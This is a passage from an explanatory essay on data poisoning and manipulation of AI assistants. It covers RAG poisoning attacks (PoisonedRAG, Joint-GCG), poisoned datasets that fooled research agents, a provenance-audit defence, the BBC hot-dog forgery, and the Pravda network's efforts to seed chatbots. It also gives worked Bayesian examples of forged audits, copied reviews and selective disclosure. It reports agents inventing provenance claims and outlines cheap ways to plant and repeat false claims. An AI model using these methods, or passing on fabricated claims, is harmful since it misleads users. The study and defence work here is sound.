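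The scoring slightly overstated the attack's success because the researchers counted any reply that contained the false answer, even if the model mentioned it only to reject it. When they read the replies themselves, the success rate against GPT-4 on the smallest collection fell from 97% to 92%. A bigger limitation is that all the models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Attacks that need fewer forgeries

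The system retrieved five documents per question, and in the full attack on the smallest collection an average of 4.8 of them were forged. The model therefore received very little accurate text and hardly had to choose between true and false claims. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) makes the same criticism, arguing that the PoisonedRAG attack works only if the forged texts outnumber the texts with the correct answer among those retrieved.

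The figures from Zou and colleagues are compatible with that, but they show that the forger may not need most of the five places. On the web collection, the plain false passages took up an average of 1.8 places and succeeded 57% of the time, presumably because many of the genuine documents were on the right subject but didn't contain the answer.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-GCG*, typically planted only one document per question. Their method adds a string of text to the document and adjusts it automatically until it both raises the document's rank and pushes the model towards the false answer. Earlier methods had optimised for the retriever and the model separately. Optimising for them together raised the success rate by 5% on average and by up to 25%. The team also found that a forged document influences the answer more when it ranks higher among those retrieved, so a closer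 match with the question makes the document both more likely to be retrieved and more influential once it is.

This method requires much more from the attacker, who needs full access to the internal workings of both the retriever and the model. Many firms build their systems from open components that anyone can download, so an attacker could have this access. An attacker without it could prepare the document on a similar system and hope that it works on the target. When Wang and colleagues tested this on models they had not used to write the text, the highest success rate was 57%.

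Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) still used the original set-up in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, testing a detector on the same three collections with five forged texts for five retrieval places. The detector caught more than 90% of the attacks on nearly all the models they tried. It looks for influential words that recur across several retrieved documents. In the reported settings a phrase has to appear in at least three of them, so a single forged document of the kind Wang and colleagues used would probably not trigger it.

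### A forged dataset among genuine ones

Gyevnár and colleagues ran a more realistic test, using current agents that search for data and write up their findings. They did not assume that the attacker knew the question, so one author altered the datasets and another independently wrote the research prompts from a description of each topic, without mentioning any dataset.

The researchers chose five topics: discrimination in hiring, immigration and fertility in Europe, the race of drivers stopped by police in Philadelphia, the safety of self-driving cars, and the effect of generative AI on people's motivation in later tasks. For each topic they took a genuine dataset and made two poisoned versions, one that contradicted what the genuine data showed and one that exaggerated it.

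The alterations were simple. The genuine hiring data stopped in 2021 and the Philadelphia data in mid-2018, so the researchers added invented studies and traffic stops with later dates. For the motivation topic, they raised or lowered the scores participants had reported. The self-driving data lacked the mileage figures needed for a fair comparison with human drivers, so the researchers invented some. Every dataset also came with a misleading description. The researchers did not write any fake papers to support the data.

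They placed the datasets on GitHub, Hugging Face, Kaggle and the Open Science Framework, four sites for sharing code and data. Three agents then researched each topic: Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Each run used a short neutral prompt, a more detailed one or a long critical one. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 450 runs.

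The agents retrieved the poisoned dataset in 84.2% of runs. In 49.6% they reported poisoned results without any caveat, which the researchers called full success. In another 9.8% the results appeared with a caveat or a partial warning. The direction of the lie made no measurable difference. In terms of the two conditions, full success breaks down as

0.842 × 0.588 = 0.496

so once an agent had downloaded the forgery, the chance that it passed on the results without a caveat was about 59%. The scoring rule counted poisoned statistics as well as poisoned conclusions, so the share of reports that reached a false conclusion may be somewhat lower than 49.6%.

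The agents flagged the manipulation in only 27 of 450 runs (6%). In 23 of those, the agent mistook it for a methodological or reporting error, and in the other four it identified deliberate poisoning.

| Agent | Full success of the attack | Manipulation flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 62.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code | 55.3% | 4.7% |
| Codex | 31.3% | 11.3% |

Codex did best on both measures, but its better detection explains only a small part of its advantage. Compared with Gemini CLI, it flagged the manipulation 9 percentage points more often, while the attack fully succeeded against it 31 points less often. The rate of full success varied about as much between topics as between agents, from 35.6% for self-driving cars to 68.9% for motivation. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that the self-driving prompts encouraged doubt about the data, and that the agents had weaker expectations about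 motivation because it is a new research question. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them separately.

The longer, more critical prompts reduced the share of runs with a poisoned conclusion, from 61.3% with the neutral prompt to 26.7% with the critical one. Most of this drop came after retrieval, although Gyevnár and colleagues attribute a large part of it to agents not retrieving the dataset. Retrieval fell only from 90.7% to 76.7%, which on its own would have lowered the share of poisoned conclusions to about 52%. The agents often set the data aside as unsuitable for the methods the prompt asked for, such as causal analysis, without suspecting a forgery. Flagging did not rise reliably with more critical prompts.

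Agents that fetched both the genuine dataset and its poisoned copy sometimes questioned the methods behind the genuine data and accepted the altered version. The false description had prompted this with claims of methodological faults in the original study. One agent wrote that the poisoned dataset came from a pre-registered study, meaning one whose plan the scientists had published in advance, although this was not in the description. Another wrote that a peer-reviewed paper cited the poisoned dataset, when it cited only the genuine one. Gyevnár and colleagues report these cases without counting them, so it is unclear how common they were.

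### Adding a provenance audit

In a second experiment of 450 runs, Gyevnár and colleagues tested two defences that anyone can add through written instructions. The first told the agent to act as an honest, rigorous and critical scientist. The second added a provenance audit, which required the agent to look for credible papers that used the dataset, check signs of use such as downloads and stars, search for statistical anomalies, compare the data with related datasets, and consider whether someone had deliberately manipulated the dataset.

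| Outcome, 150 runs each | Neutral prompt | Scientist instructions | Scientist instructions and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent used the poisoned data | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| Full success of the attack | not given separately | 16.7% | 0% |
| Full or partial success | 77.3% | 55.3% | 8.7% |
| Manipulation flagged | 8.0% | 30.7% | 77.3% |

The scientist instructions made agents more hesitant about their conclusions but barely changed which data they analysed. The audit stopped many agents from using the poisoned data at all, but agents with the audit still used it in 60 of 150 runs. In 13 of those runs, the poisoned results reached the report with a caveat or a partial warning. In the others, the agent either recognised the poisoning or left the results out. A manager who reads only the headline figure in one of those 13 reports could still be misled.

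Zero in 150 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%. More importantly, the attacker did not adapt to the audit. Three of the four platforms count a dataset owner's own downloads, so an attacker could easily inflate the count, and could also write a paper that cites the data. A comparison with other datasets should be harder to defeat, unless the attacker forges those too.

Of the five checks, the agent's score on the comparison with related datasets best predicted a high-risk rating, followed by its score on the search for statistical anomalies. Because the agent produced both the scores and the rating, this shows what agents relied on when they rated a dataset as risky, which may differ from what would best separate forged data from genuine data. The researchers did not report runs with one check removed, so it is hard to say whether a shorter audit would work as well.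 The audit produced few false alarms, advising against genuine datasets in three cases, all of which had real anomalies.

The experiment's design limits how far its results apply to the open web. To avoid spreading false data, the researchers kept the datasets in private repositories and made them look public through a search tool they had written. They told the agents to use this tool before searching more widely. In a small check without that instruction, agents still looked for datasets, but the 84.2% retrieval rate is not an estimate for real repositories. All the data were tables, and all the topics were social questions on which experts disagree. An agent may have firmer expectations about chemistry or medicine. A language model scored the runs, although its scores agreed well with those of a researcher who checked a tenth of them. Gyevnár and colleagues say nobody has yet observed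 the attack outside the laboratory.

### One invented web page

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested a forgery on public AI products. He published an article on his own website that ranked the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists, put himself first, and cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. He included some real reporters, with their permission, and made up others. He explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that ChatGPT and Google's AI search were repeating the claims within 24 hours. His site gets little traffic. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, the topic was easy to dominate because hardly anyone searches for it.

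The test met both conditions under nearly ideal circumstances. No other page answered the question, so his page was almost certain to rank near the top, and no genuine document contradicted it. According to Futurism, the training data contained nothing relevant either. The assistants sometimes cited his page, but a citation helps little if people do not open it.

The attack did not work on every chatbot. Infobae's *Engañan a Gemini y ChatGPT para que den información falsa* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chatbot recognised that the article might be a joke and did not repeat its claims. This suggests that a forgery can fail the generation condition even when it is the only document on the subject. However, a ridiculous claim is easier to detect than a fabricated delivery record, which would not look like a joke.

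A second reporter, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, published a similar article with herself in first place, but the AI answer still named Germain. Germain thinks this was mainly because several pages now repeated his claim, including his BBC article, even though that article said the claim was false. This suggests that a new forgery may struggle to displace an earlier one, but the AI answer was still repeating the first false claim.

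Germain also said he had found more serious examples, including information about a medical product that came from a fake study posted by a company. It is hard to judge how common such cases are without more detail, but they show that people use the method for more than jokes.

Google and OpenAI both told the BBC that their tools can make mistakes. According to Infobae, Google said its filters keep 99% of results free of spam, and OpenAI said it works to detect and stop attempts at manipulation. Google's figure is an average over all results, so it is weak evidence about rare questions with a single source, where a forgery is most likely to succeed.

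In May 2026 Google added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to the definition of spam in its spam policies. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from results. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google describes the change as a clarification of rules it already enforced.

This policy addresses the retrieval condition, since a page that does not appear in the results cannot influence the answer. It does not make a model more careful with the pages that remain. Many of the practices Google lists leave technical traces, such as hidden text, bought links or large numbers of nearly identical pages, but a single false article published openly does not, so Google would have to detect the falsehood or the intention behind it.

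### Do laboratory collections favour the attacker?

Readers have good reasons to distrust success rates above 90%. Zou and colleagues let the attacker know the exact question in advance, whereas a real attacker has to guess how a buyer will phrase it. They also allowed as many forged texts as there were places in the context. Their retriever ranked documents by similarity alone, without considering reputation. The questions had short factual answers, while a decision about a supplier draws on many conflicting facts.

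The attacker also needs a way to add the forgery to the collection. Zou and colleagues suggest editing Wikipedia, posting on the web or getting help from an insider. Anyone can publish a web page, but an outsider cannot normally add a file to a company's private records.

The two later tests remove some of these advantages, but each keeps at least one condition that helps the forger. Gyevnár and colleagues withheld the prompts from the attacker, let genuine datasets compete with the forgery, and used far more capable agents. Full success fell to about half, well below 97% but still high for an attack that requires one upload. Germain's test used live products with their real search engines and filters, but the forgery faced no competition from genuine pages.

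The objection therefore lowers the expected success rate but does not remove the threat. It is strongest for subjects with many reliable sources, where one forged page has to compete with them to be retrieved and then outweigh any that contradict it. It is much weaker for subjects that few people write about, such as Germain's hot-dog contest or an obscure supplier. If that supplier has a poor record, it also has a motive to publish false claims about itself.

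The BBC test cannot show how quickly a forgery loses its effect as more genuine documents contradict it, which is what a buyer would most like to know. Gyevnár and colleagues recorded how many other datasets each agent retrieved, but used the figure only to check whether it explained the differences between topics. Their cases of agents doubting genuine data suggest that extra evidence may help less than hoped, particularly if the forger has written a reply to it in advance.

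### A forged audit report on supplier B

B's 20 genuine reviews left the odds at 1:16 that it is reliable. Now suppose B posts a forged report in which an independent auditor approves its factory and its delivery record. Genuine reports of this kind are strong evidence. If half of all reliable suppliers can show one, but only one unreliable supplier in 200 can, the report has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 / 0.005 = 100. An assistant that takes the forgery at face value calculates

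final odds = 1/16 × 100 = 6.25, or 6.25:1

which is a probability of 86%. One document has reversed the recommendation, while all twelve unfavourable reviews are still in the collection.

Retrieval can make this worse. The calculation assumes that the assistant reads all 20 reviews, but if k is five and the forged report is retrieved, the assistant reads only four. If one of those is favourable and three are unfavourable, they reduce even starting odds to 1:4, and the report then raises the odds to 25:1, or a probability of 96%. The forger also needs little skill to get the report retrieved if the manufacturer lets suppliers upload their own certificates, since few other documents in that collection will be about B.

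The assistant's mistake is to use the ratio for a genuine audit when it has only seen a document that looks like one. Suppose that reliable suppliers never forge reports, and that a fraction f of the unreliable suppliers without a genuine report post a fake. The correct ratio is then

LR = 0.5 / (0.005 + 0.995 × f)

If f is 5%, the ratio drops from 100 to about 9. The final odds become 0.57:1, a probability of 36%, and the assistant should still advise against B. The report should change the decision only if f is below about 2.6%. As language models make convincing reports easier to produce, f is likely to rise, and even a genuine report will then be weaker evidence for a buyer who cannot verify it. The manufacturer can check the report by contacting the auditor through an address that B did not supply. If the auditor confirms that it issued the report, the ratio returns to 100.

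## Repeating and amplifying a claim

A buyer who doubts an audit report can phone the auditor, but a repeated claim gives the buyer nobody to phone. Suppose B takes one of its genuine favourable reviews and gets nine more websites to publish it. The customer exists and the delivery took place, so every copy passes a check that looks at one page at a time. An assistant that treats the copies as nine new customers doubles the odds nine times:

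final odds = 1/16 × 2⁹ = 32, or 32:1

That is a probability of 97%, up from 6%. If the assistant counts correctly, the copies leave the odds of B unchanged at 1:16.

Even a factor of 1 can be too high. The right factor is the chance that a reliable supplier would spread a review in this way, divided by the chance that an unreliable one would. If one in ten reliable suppliers does it and four in ten unreliable ones do, the copies multiply the odds that B is reliable by 1/4, bringing them down to 1:64, so a buyer who notices the copying should trust B less than before.

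### Where copies have an effect

Training adds up the parameter changes from each example, so ten copies of a page change the parameters roughly ten times as much as one. Developers can limit this by removing duplicates, as the NSA guidance recommends, but it warns that near-duplicates with small differences in formatting or abbreviations are harder to find. Someone who wants to keep copies from being removed therefore has a reason to reword them. John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who runs pro-Russian websites, told a conference that more varied material has more influence on training, according to The Decoder.

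Repetition can raise a page's search rank. PageRank, the best-known ranking method, scores a page by the number and importance of the pages that link to it, and it counts critical links the same as favourable ones. *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) quotes Marc Faddoul, director of the auditing group AI Forensics, who thinks that press articles exposing a propaganda network may have raised its sites in search results. A similar effect may have helped the BBC journalist's hot-dog claim.

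Copies take up places in an assistant's context. A retriever that ranks documents only by similarity gives identical texts identical scores, so if one copy ranks first, the others rank directly after it. An assistant with room for five documents would then read the same review five times and none of B's 12 complaints. If each reading doubles the odds, five readings also turn even odds into 32:1, and B needs only four extra copies for that. A search engine that drops identical results prevents this repetition, unless the copies differ in wording.

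### The Pravda network

The Russian propaganda network Pravda repeats claims on a much larger scale, through automated websites that look like news outlets. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), it produces no original content and republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counted 3.6 million Pravda articles in 2024 and 6.3 million in 2025, by which time the network had nearly 300 active sites.

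The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) examined 108 of the network's new domains and subdomains and concluded that the network "appears to be set up to flood" language models with pro-Kremlin content. The group used the term "LLM grooming" for publishing large amounts of text where developers' crawlers will collect it, so that later models repeat it. It warned of a likely effect on training data but did not measure one.

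Marchl and colleagues traced a story that shows how the copying works. A Russian influence operation called Matryoshka, which impersonates credible organisations, invented a Human Rights Watch report that 450 Ukrainians die each month crossing the river Tisza to avoid the draft. Eleven Pravda sites repeated it. Ukrainian officials had counted 70 deaths at all the country's borders since February 2022. When NewsGuard asked Anthropic's Claude a question that assumed the story was true, Claude confirmed it and cited the Pravda network's Slovak site. A system that counts each web address as a separate source would find at least eleven sources for the story.

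The scale of the network's output is more certain than whether its operators are aiming at chatbots. As evidence that they are, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, cite a talk in which Dougan told Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". But Dougan runs separate outlets that imitate American news sites, so his talk shows what one propagandist hopes for, not why someone else built Pravda. The other evidence is circumstantial. The sites are easy for crawlers to read and seem to have few human readers, but the same is true of a lot of ordinary spam.

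### Why the audits disagree

Sadeghi and Blachez made the network famous in March 2025 by reporting that ten leading chatbots repeated its false claims 33% of the time. A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, tested four chatbots and found that 5% of answers supported the false claims. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reported that about 70% of answers repeated Kremlin-aligned claims. The results differ mostly because the teams asked different questions and counted different things.

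| Audit | Questions | Systems tested | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false stories that Pravda had spread | 10 chatbots | Repeating the false claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 yes-or-no questions, 5 of them adapted from NewsGuard | 4 chatbots, 416 answers | Confirming the false claim | 5% |
| Marchl and colleagues, April 2026 | 10 pro-Kremlin falsehoods, worded as ordinary users might ask | Free version of Claude, 20 answers | Repeating the false claim | 15% |
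| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, 128 answers each | Repeating the claim, with or without a warning | 70% and 71% |

The wording of a question can account for much of the difference. NewsGuard writes three prompts for each false claim: a neutral one, a leading one that assumes the claim is true, and a "malign" one that asks for help in spreading it. According to The Daily Declaration (2025), one of NewsGuard's 2025 prompts was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Alyukov and colleagues asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" and required a yes or no followed by sources. Their version makes it easier for a chatbot to say no. Leading questions are a fair test, because people who have seen a rumour often ask about it that way, though nobody outside the AI companies knows how often.

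The scoring rules differ just as much. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard published neither its full prompts nor its coding scheme, and that its 33% figure counted both chatbots that endorsed a claim and chatbots that flagged it as disinformation. The Global Disinformation Index counted these separately. Among answers that repeated a claim, 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's presented it as true, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) gives a rate of 24% for Pravda's claims, but that figure includes chatbots that failed to answer.

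Results also vary widely between products, which averages do not show. Alyukov and colleagues found links to Pravda sites in 34 of the 416 chatbot answers they studied (8%). Microsoft's Copilot gave 28 of these, out of its 104 answers, and xAI's Grok gave the other six. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini never cited the network, yet Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Only four answers in the study used a Pravda link to support a false claim, so at least 17 of the 21 had some other source, or none that the chatbot showed.

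It is hard to blame the Pravda network for every false answer about one of its stories. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims from the news in general and found that they repeated them more than 28% of the time. The chatbots and claims differed from those in the test of Pravda's stories, so the comparison is rough, but that test's rate of about a third may reflect how chatbots handle falsehoods more than it reflects Pravda's influence.

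In 2026, Claude cited Russian state-affiliated sources in 3 of 20 answers. Marchl and colleagues describe this as a sharp increase from 4% in seven earlier audits, but 3 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 3% and 38%, a range that includes the earlier figure.

### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues explain their results by data voids, subjects on which few reliable pages exist. A search for such a subject returns whatever there is, and an assistant that has to answer from the results repeats it. They put each question to every chatbot eight times, four from Manchester and four from Bern, so the citation rates for different kinds of question are easy to compare:

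- Three broad questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, produced no Pravda links in 96 answers.
- Five questions adapted from NewsGuard produced 14 links in 160 answers (9%).
- Five questions that closely matched obscure Pravda stories, such as one about 13 Pentagon laboratories in Armenia, produced 20 links in 160 answers (12.5%).

They argue that if grooming worked, Pravda links would turn up on every kind of question, not only obscure ones. They add that the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media cover the subject, while someone exploiting data voids would concentrate on niche stories.

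The pattern is convincing, but it does not separate the two explanations as well as Alyukov and colleagues suggest. A network trying to influence chatbots would produce the same pattern, because its pages should succeed first where they have the least competition. It would not need to target the gaps, since anyone who publishes millions of articles will fill some by accident. Alyukov and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out deliberate targeting, and that someone can create a data void on purpose.

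Inventing an event is the easiest way to make a claim that reliable outlets are unlikely to contradict, because they rarely report that something did not happen. Russian state-aligned sites announced that Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not, and mainstream outlets had no reason to mention the place. The Global Disinformation Index asked Mistral and Claude whether Russia had taken the village. Mistral's eight answers ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to stating it as fact. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation.

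Pravda's volume has earned it few citations on subjects that other people do write about. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, collected 31,739 AI answers about parliamentary elections in Latvia and Sweden. Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* reports that the answers contained 4,531 citations of sources that the researchers classed as belonging to or influenced by hostile states. Pravda accounted for 44 of these, or 1%. The assistants cited the Russian foreign ministry and the state outlet Sputnik far more often. When journalists at the German broadcaster NDR put 30 queries to chatbots, only two answers named Pravda as a source, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

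The language of the question mattered much more in the Latvian data. At least one source from the hostile category appeared in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, compared with 9.8% of English answers and 4% of Latvian answers. UA.News' *In Latvia, 34.6% of AI responses in Russian cited hostile sources* reports the researchers' caution that a citation does not prove the assistant repeated disinformation. A buyer who asks about a foreign supplier in the supplier's language may see the same effect without any propaganda, because the answer will draw on what the local press and the supplier's own websites have published.

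One page can be enough to fill a data void, as the hot-dog article was, but extra copies are useful partly because they are hard to remove. The Decoder reported that in March 2025 Copilot stopped quoting Pravda directly and began to use the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media site. Copilot may not have stopped entirely, since Alyukov and colleagues recorded its 28 links to Pravda sites on 22 April.

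The Global Disinformation Index tested a blocklist of 191 sites on Claude. The list removed nearly all of these sites from the search results. They appeared in 30 of 34 answers without the list and in one with it. But Claude agreed with the false claim about as often either way, in 10 and 13 of the 34 answers. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit. One possible explanation is that the same claims were on sites the list did not cover.

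### Has repetition changed any model?

These audits mostly tested products that search the web. A link to Pravda shows that the assistant found the page when it answered, but does not show what the model absorbed in training. An answer without a link may still have drawn on a search, because Claude Sonnet 5 searched in two ways during the Global Disinformation Index's tests and only one produced citations.

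To show an effect on training, researchers would have to switch off web search and compare two models that differ only in whether their training data included the network's pages. Nobody outside a large developer could easily do this. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), reports a weaker but practical test. The lab first checked which propaganda pages had reached the Common Crawl web archive. It then gave the opening sentence of an archived article to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta that has not been trained as a chatbot, and tested whether the model could complete the article word for word.

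Common Crawl held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release of the archive contains roughly 2 billion pages, so all 40,000 would make up 0.002% of a single release. They could matter more on narrow subjects that few other pages discuss. The lab could not test whether any model had memorised them, because Llama's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

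The lab did find other propaganda in Llama, which reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The lab found no such reproduction of pages from Reliable Russian News, a site run by another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of them. It concludes that being in the archive doesn't guarantee that a page is used to train a model. Llama may instead have been trained on these pages, but too few times on each to memorise it, and the test cannot distinguish this from exclusion.

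A model can also memorise an RT article well enough to complete it from its first sentence, yet still reject the article's claim when a user asks about it. DFRLab writes that training data "has already been compromised", and cites the 250-document study as proof that so few pages can compromise a large model's answers. But the gibberish in that study had no clean text to compete with, whereas a claim about the war in Ukraine competes with a huge amount of it. The company preferences that Graf and colleagues planted are a closer comparison, and those mostly faded in later training. Worrying about training is reasonable, but the evidence so far shows only that some propaganda gets into the training data.

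### Commercial repetition

A supplier can copy these methods on a small budget. Leaked files from Dougan's laptop describe 43,000 AI-written articles a month at a cost of about $23,000, according to Cybernews' *Leak reveals how former US marine tried to trick Claude*. That is roughly 53 cents an article, so a hundred articles about B would cost about $53, plus whatever B pays for domains. A single contract could be worth thousands of times as much.

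Paid press releases are the mildest form, since a careful reader can see that the company wrote them, but they do reach models. DFRLab gave Llama the names of companies from announcements by public-relations firms in Glassbridge, a network that also distributes Chinese state media, and the model completed the companies' phone numbers and web addresses. Common Crawl had saved most of Glassbridge's news pages without their text, which appeared only after a browser ran a script, but it could read the press releases because they were in plain HTML.

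Bought reviews are harder to judge. If the reviewer never dealt with B, the review is a forgery. But B can also offer a discount to real customers who post a favourable review, and then every review describes a real delivery. Suppose that with the discount, a reliable supplier gets a favourable review 95% of the time and an unreliable one 90% of the time. Each favourable review multiplies the odds that B is reliable by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, whereas an unpaid one would double them. Ten of these reviews should multiply the odds by about 1.7, but an assistant with no information about the discount will multiply them by 1,024.

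Lists of "best suppliers" work mainly through retrieval, because they contain the words a buyer is likely to type. The hot-dog ranking was a list of this kind on one site. A marketer with ten sites could publish ten lists that all include B but differ in their order and other entries, and each list could cite the others as support.

Coordinated accounts do something similar on forums and social media. One account asks which supplier to use, several others recommend B, and more upvote those answers. Copilot's use of VK posts shows that assistants may draw on social media posts even when they avoid the websites behind them.

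None of the political audits measured how well these commercial versions work, so the success rates they found may not apply to B. B probably has an easier task than Pravda, because an obscure supplier is already close to a data void and its marketer can guess the few questions buyers ask.

### Does quality outweigh quantity?

An assistant could resist repetition by giving a few good sources more weight than many poor ones. The evidence on whether current systems do this is indirect and mixed. In the Latvian and Swedish answers, established institutions outweighed a network with millions of pages, which suggests that search engines and models favour well-known sources. But well-known sources can be unreliable, and these institutions included the Russian foreign ministry.

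Two smaller cases suggest the opposite. Marchl and colleagues asked Claude about an invented report, supposedly in the French magazine Le Point, that 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers had deserted while receiving medical treatment in France. Claude said the magazine had published the report. It cited Pravda's French site and apparently did not check Le Point's. In the other case, a rival reporter's page failed to displace the hot-dog ranking.

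Neither case isolates the effect of the number of sites repeating a claim. An experiment to do so would put the same false claim on one, three or ten sites, vary the reputation of those sites separately, and include one reliable page that contradicts the claim. A buyer would learn from the result how many copies it takes to outweigh one reliable source.

### Trusting what many sites report

The NSA guidance advises developers who train on web data to rely on consensus. For example, a developer might accept a caption for an image only if the same pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites instead of one. The guidance recommends this over lists of trusted domains, which it describes as ad hoc and insufficient. The blocklist test on Claude partly supports that criticism.

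The rule makes an attack harder for someone who has to break into other people's sites or buy their expired domains, but it does little against someone who already owns many sites. The invented report about the Tisza would pass a threshold of ten websites, because Pravda published it on eleven. Pravda's network could also meet a threshold of two hundred.

Such a rule also discards true claims that only one person has reported. Suppose the manufacturer's assistant accepts only reviews that appear on at least five sites. B's copied review passes, and all 12 complaints fail because each customer posted on only one site. A developer who also follows the guidance on duplicates should remove the copies before counting, and count independent owners instead of web addresses. To do this, the developer must be able to recognise reworded copies and identify hidden owners.

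A short calculation shows how much depends on independence. Suppose a supplier has n reviews on n sites, all favourable. Let c be the chance that all of them repeat a single customer's review, and assume that they otherwise come from n independent customers. At the same review rates as before, two in three for a reliable supplier and one in three for an unreliable one, the reviews together multiply the odds by

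LR = [c × 2/3 + (1 − c) × (2/3)ⁿ] / [c × 1/3 + (1 − c) × (1/3)ⁿ]

| Favourable reviews, none unfavourable | Factor if all are certainly independent | Factor if there is a 1% chance of a single source |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 18.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.1 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 2.1 |

If there is even a 1% chance that the reviews were copied, twenty unanimous reviews are weaker evidence than five. Independent customers sometimes disagree, so even a reliable supplier would get twenty favourable reviews in a row only about once in 3,300 times. As the run gets longer, copying becomes the more likely explanation, and the reviews together are then worth little more than the one they were copied from. If the buyer picks two customers from B's delivery records and both praise the firm, their answers multiply the odds that B is reliable by four, almost twice as much as the twenty web pages do.

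## Selecting and framing true information

Two customers are good evidence about B only if the buyer picks them. If B picks them, both will praise the firm whether or not it is reliable, so their praise adds almost nothing. B can treat its written record in the same way. Suppose it passes on all 8 of its favourable reviews and only 2 of the 12 unfavourable ones. An assistant that takes these ten for the whole record calculates

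final odds = 2⁸ × (1/2)² = 64, or 64:1

which is a probability of 98%, where the full record gives 6%. All ten reviews are genuine, and the two complaints even make the file look balanced.

There are four ways to mislead with true data: leaving items out, choosing which comparison to show, choosing the order of items, and choosing how to word or format them.

### When silence is bad news

A well-known argument in economics implies that leaving out unfavourable information should not work. Sanford Grossman made it in a 1981 paper on warranties, and Milgrom (1981) made it in *Good News and Bad News*, using the example of a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product. He can withhold any of them but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the law forbids false advertising. If the buyer can detect that he has withheld something, her best policy is extreme scepticism, which means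 assuming that the missing data are very unfavourable. The salesman therefore does best by disclosing everything.

Suppose, for example, that four suppliers have on-time delivery rates of 95%, 85%, 70% and 50%. A buyer who knows these rates, but not which supplier has which, expects 75% from each if they all stay silent. The best two therefore gain by publishing their rates. The buyer then expects 60% from each of the other two, so the third gains by publishing as well. Only the worst supplier has no reason to publish, and the buyer can infer its rate from its silence.

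The same scepticism would protect the manufacturer. If an assistant knew that 20 customers had reviewed B but received only ten reviews, it should count the missing ten as unfavourable. It would then reach odds of 1:16, the same as with the full record.

Readers can infer something from an omission only if they know what exists. A retrieval system gives a model a few documents without listing the ones it left out, and a supplier's upload page does not show what the supplier withheld. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose tests are occasionally inconclusive. He says so when he knows his product is good but stays silent when he knows it is bad, so the buyer cannot tell him apart from a seller with nothing to report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied the related question of why managers are reluctant to release earnings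 forecasts that would move their firm's share price.

A short calculation shows how quickly the protection disappears. Let a fraction p of all suppliers have an audit report that correctly shows whether they are reliable, and let only those with good reports publish them. Every unreliable supplier is then silent, and so are the reliable ones that never had an audit. The likelihood ratio of silence is therefore

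LR = (1 − p) / 1

Suppose a buyer gives a supplier even odds of being sound, and the supplier shows no audit report. If 95% of suppliers have a report, the probability that this one is sound falls to about 5%. If only 20% have one, it falls only to 44%. Where audits are rare, hiding a bad report therefore does little to lower a buyer's confidence in the supplier.

Language models may not be sceptical enough even when their instructions give them a way to express doubt. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) had AI judges choose between verdicts on factual claims, including one for claims that are literally true but omit context that would change the impression they give. The judges chose that verdict less often than was justified by the evidence.

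### Choosing the comparison

A supplier can also hand over accurate totals and keep quiet about how they break down. Suppose B competes with a firm called C:

| Orders | B delivered on time | C delivered on time |
|---|---|---|
| Short routes | 810 of 900 (90%) | 95 of 100 (95%) |
| Long routes | 50 of 100 (50%) | 540 of 900 (60%) |
| All routes | 860 of 1,000 (86%) | 635 of 1,000 (63.5%) |

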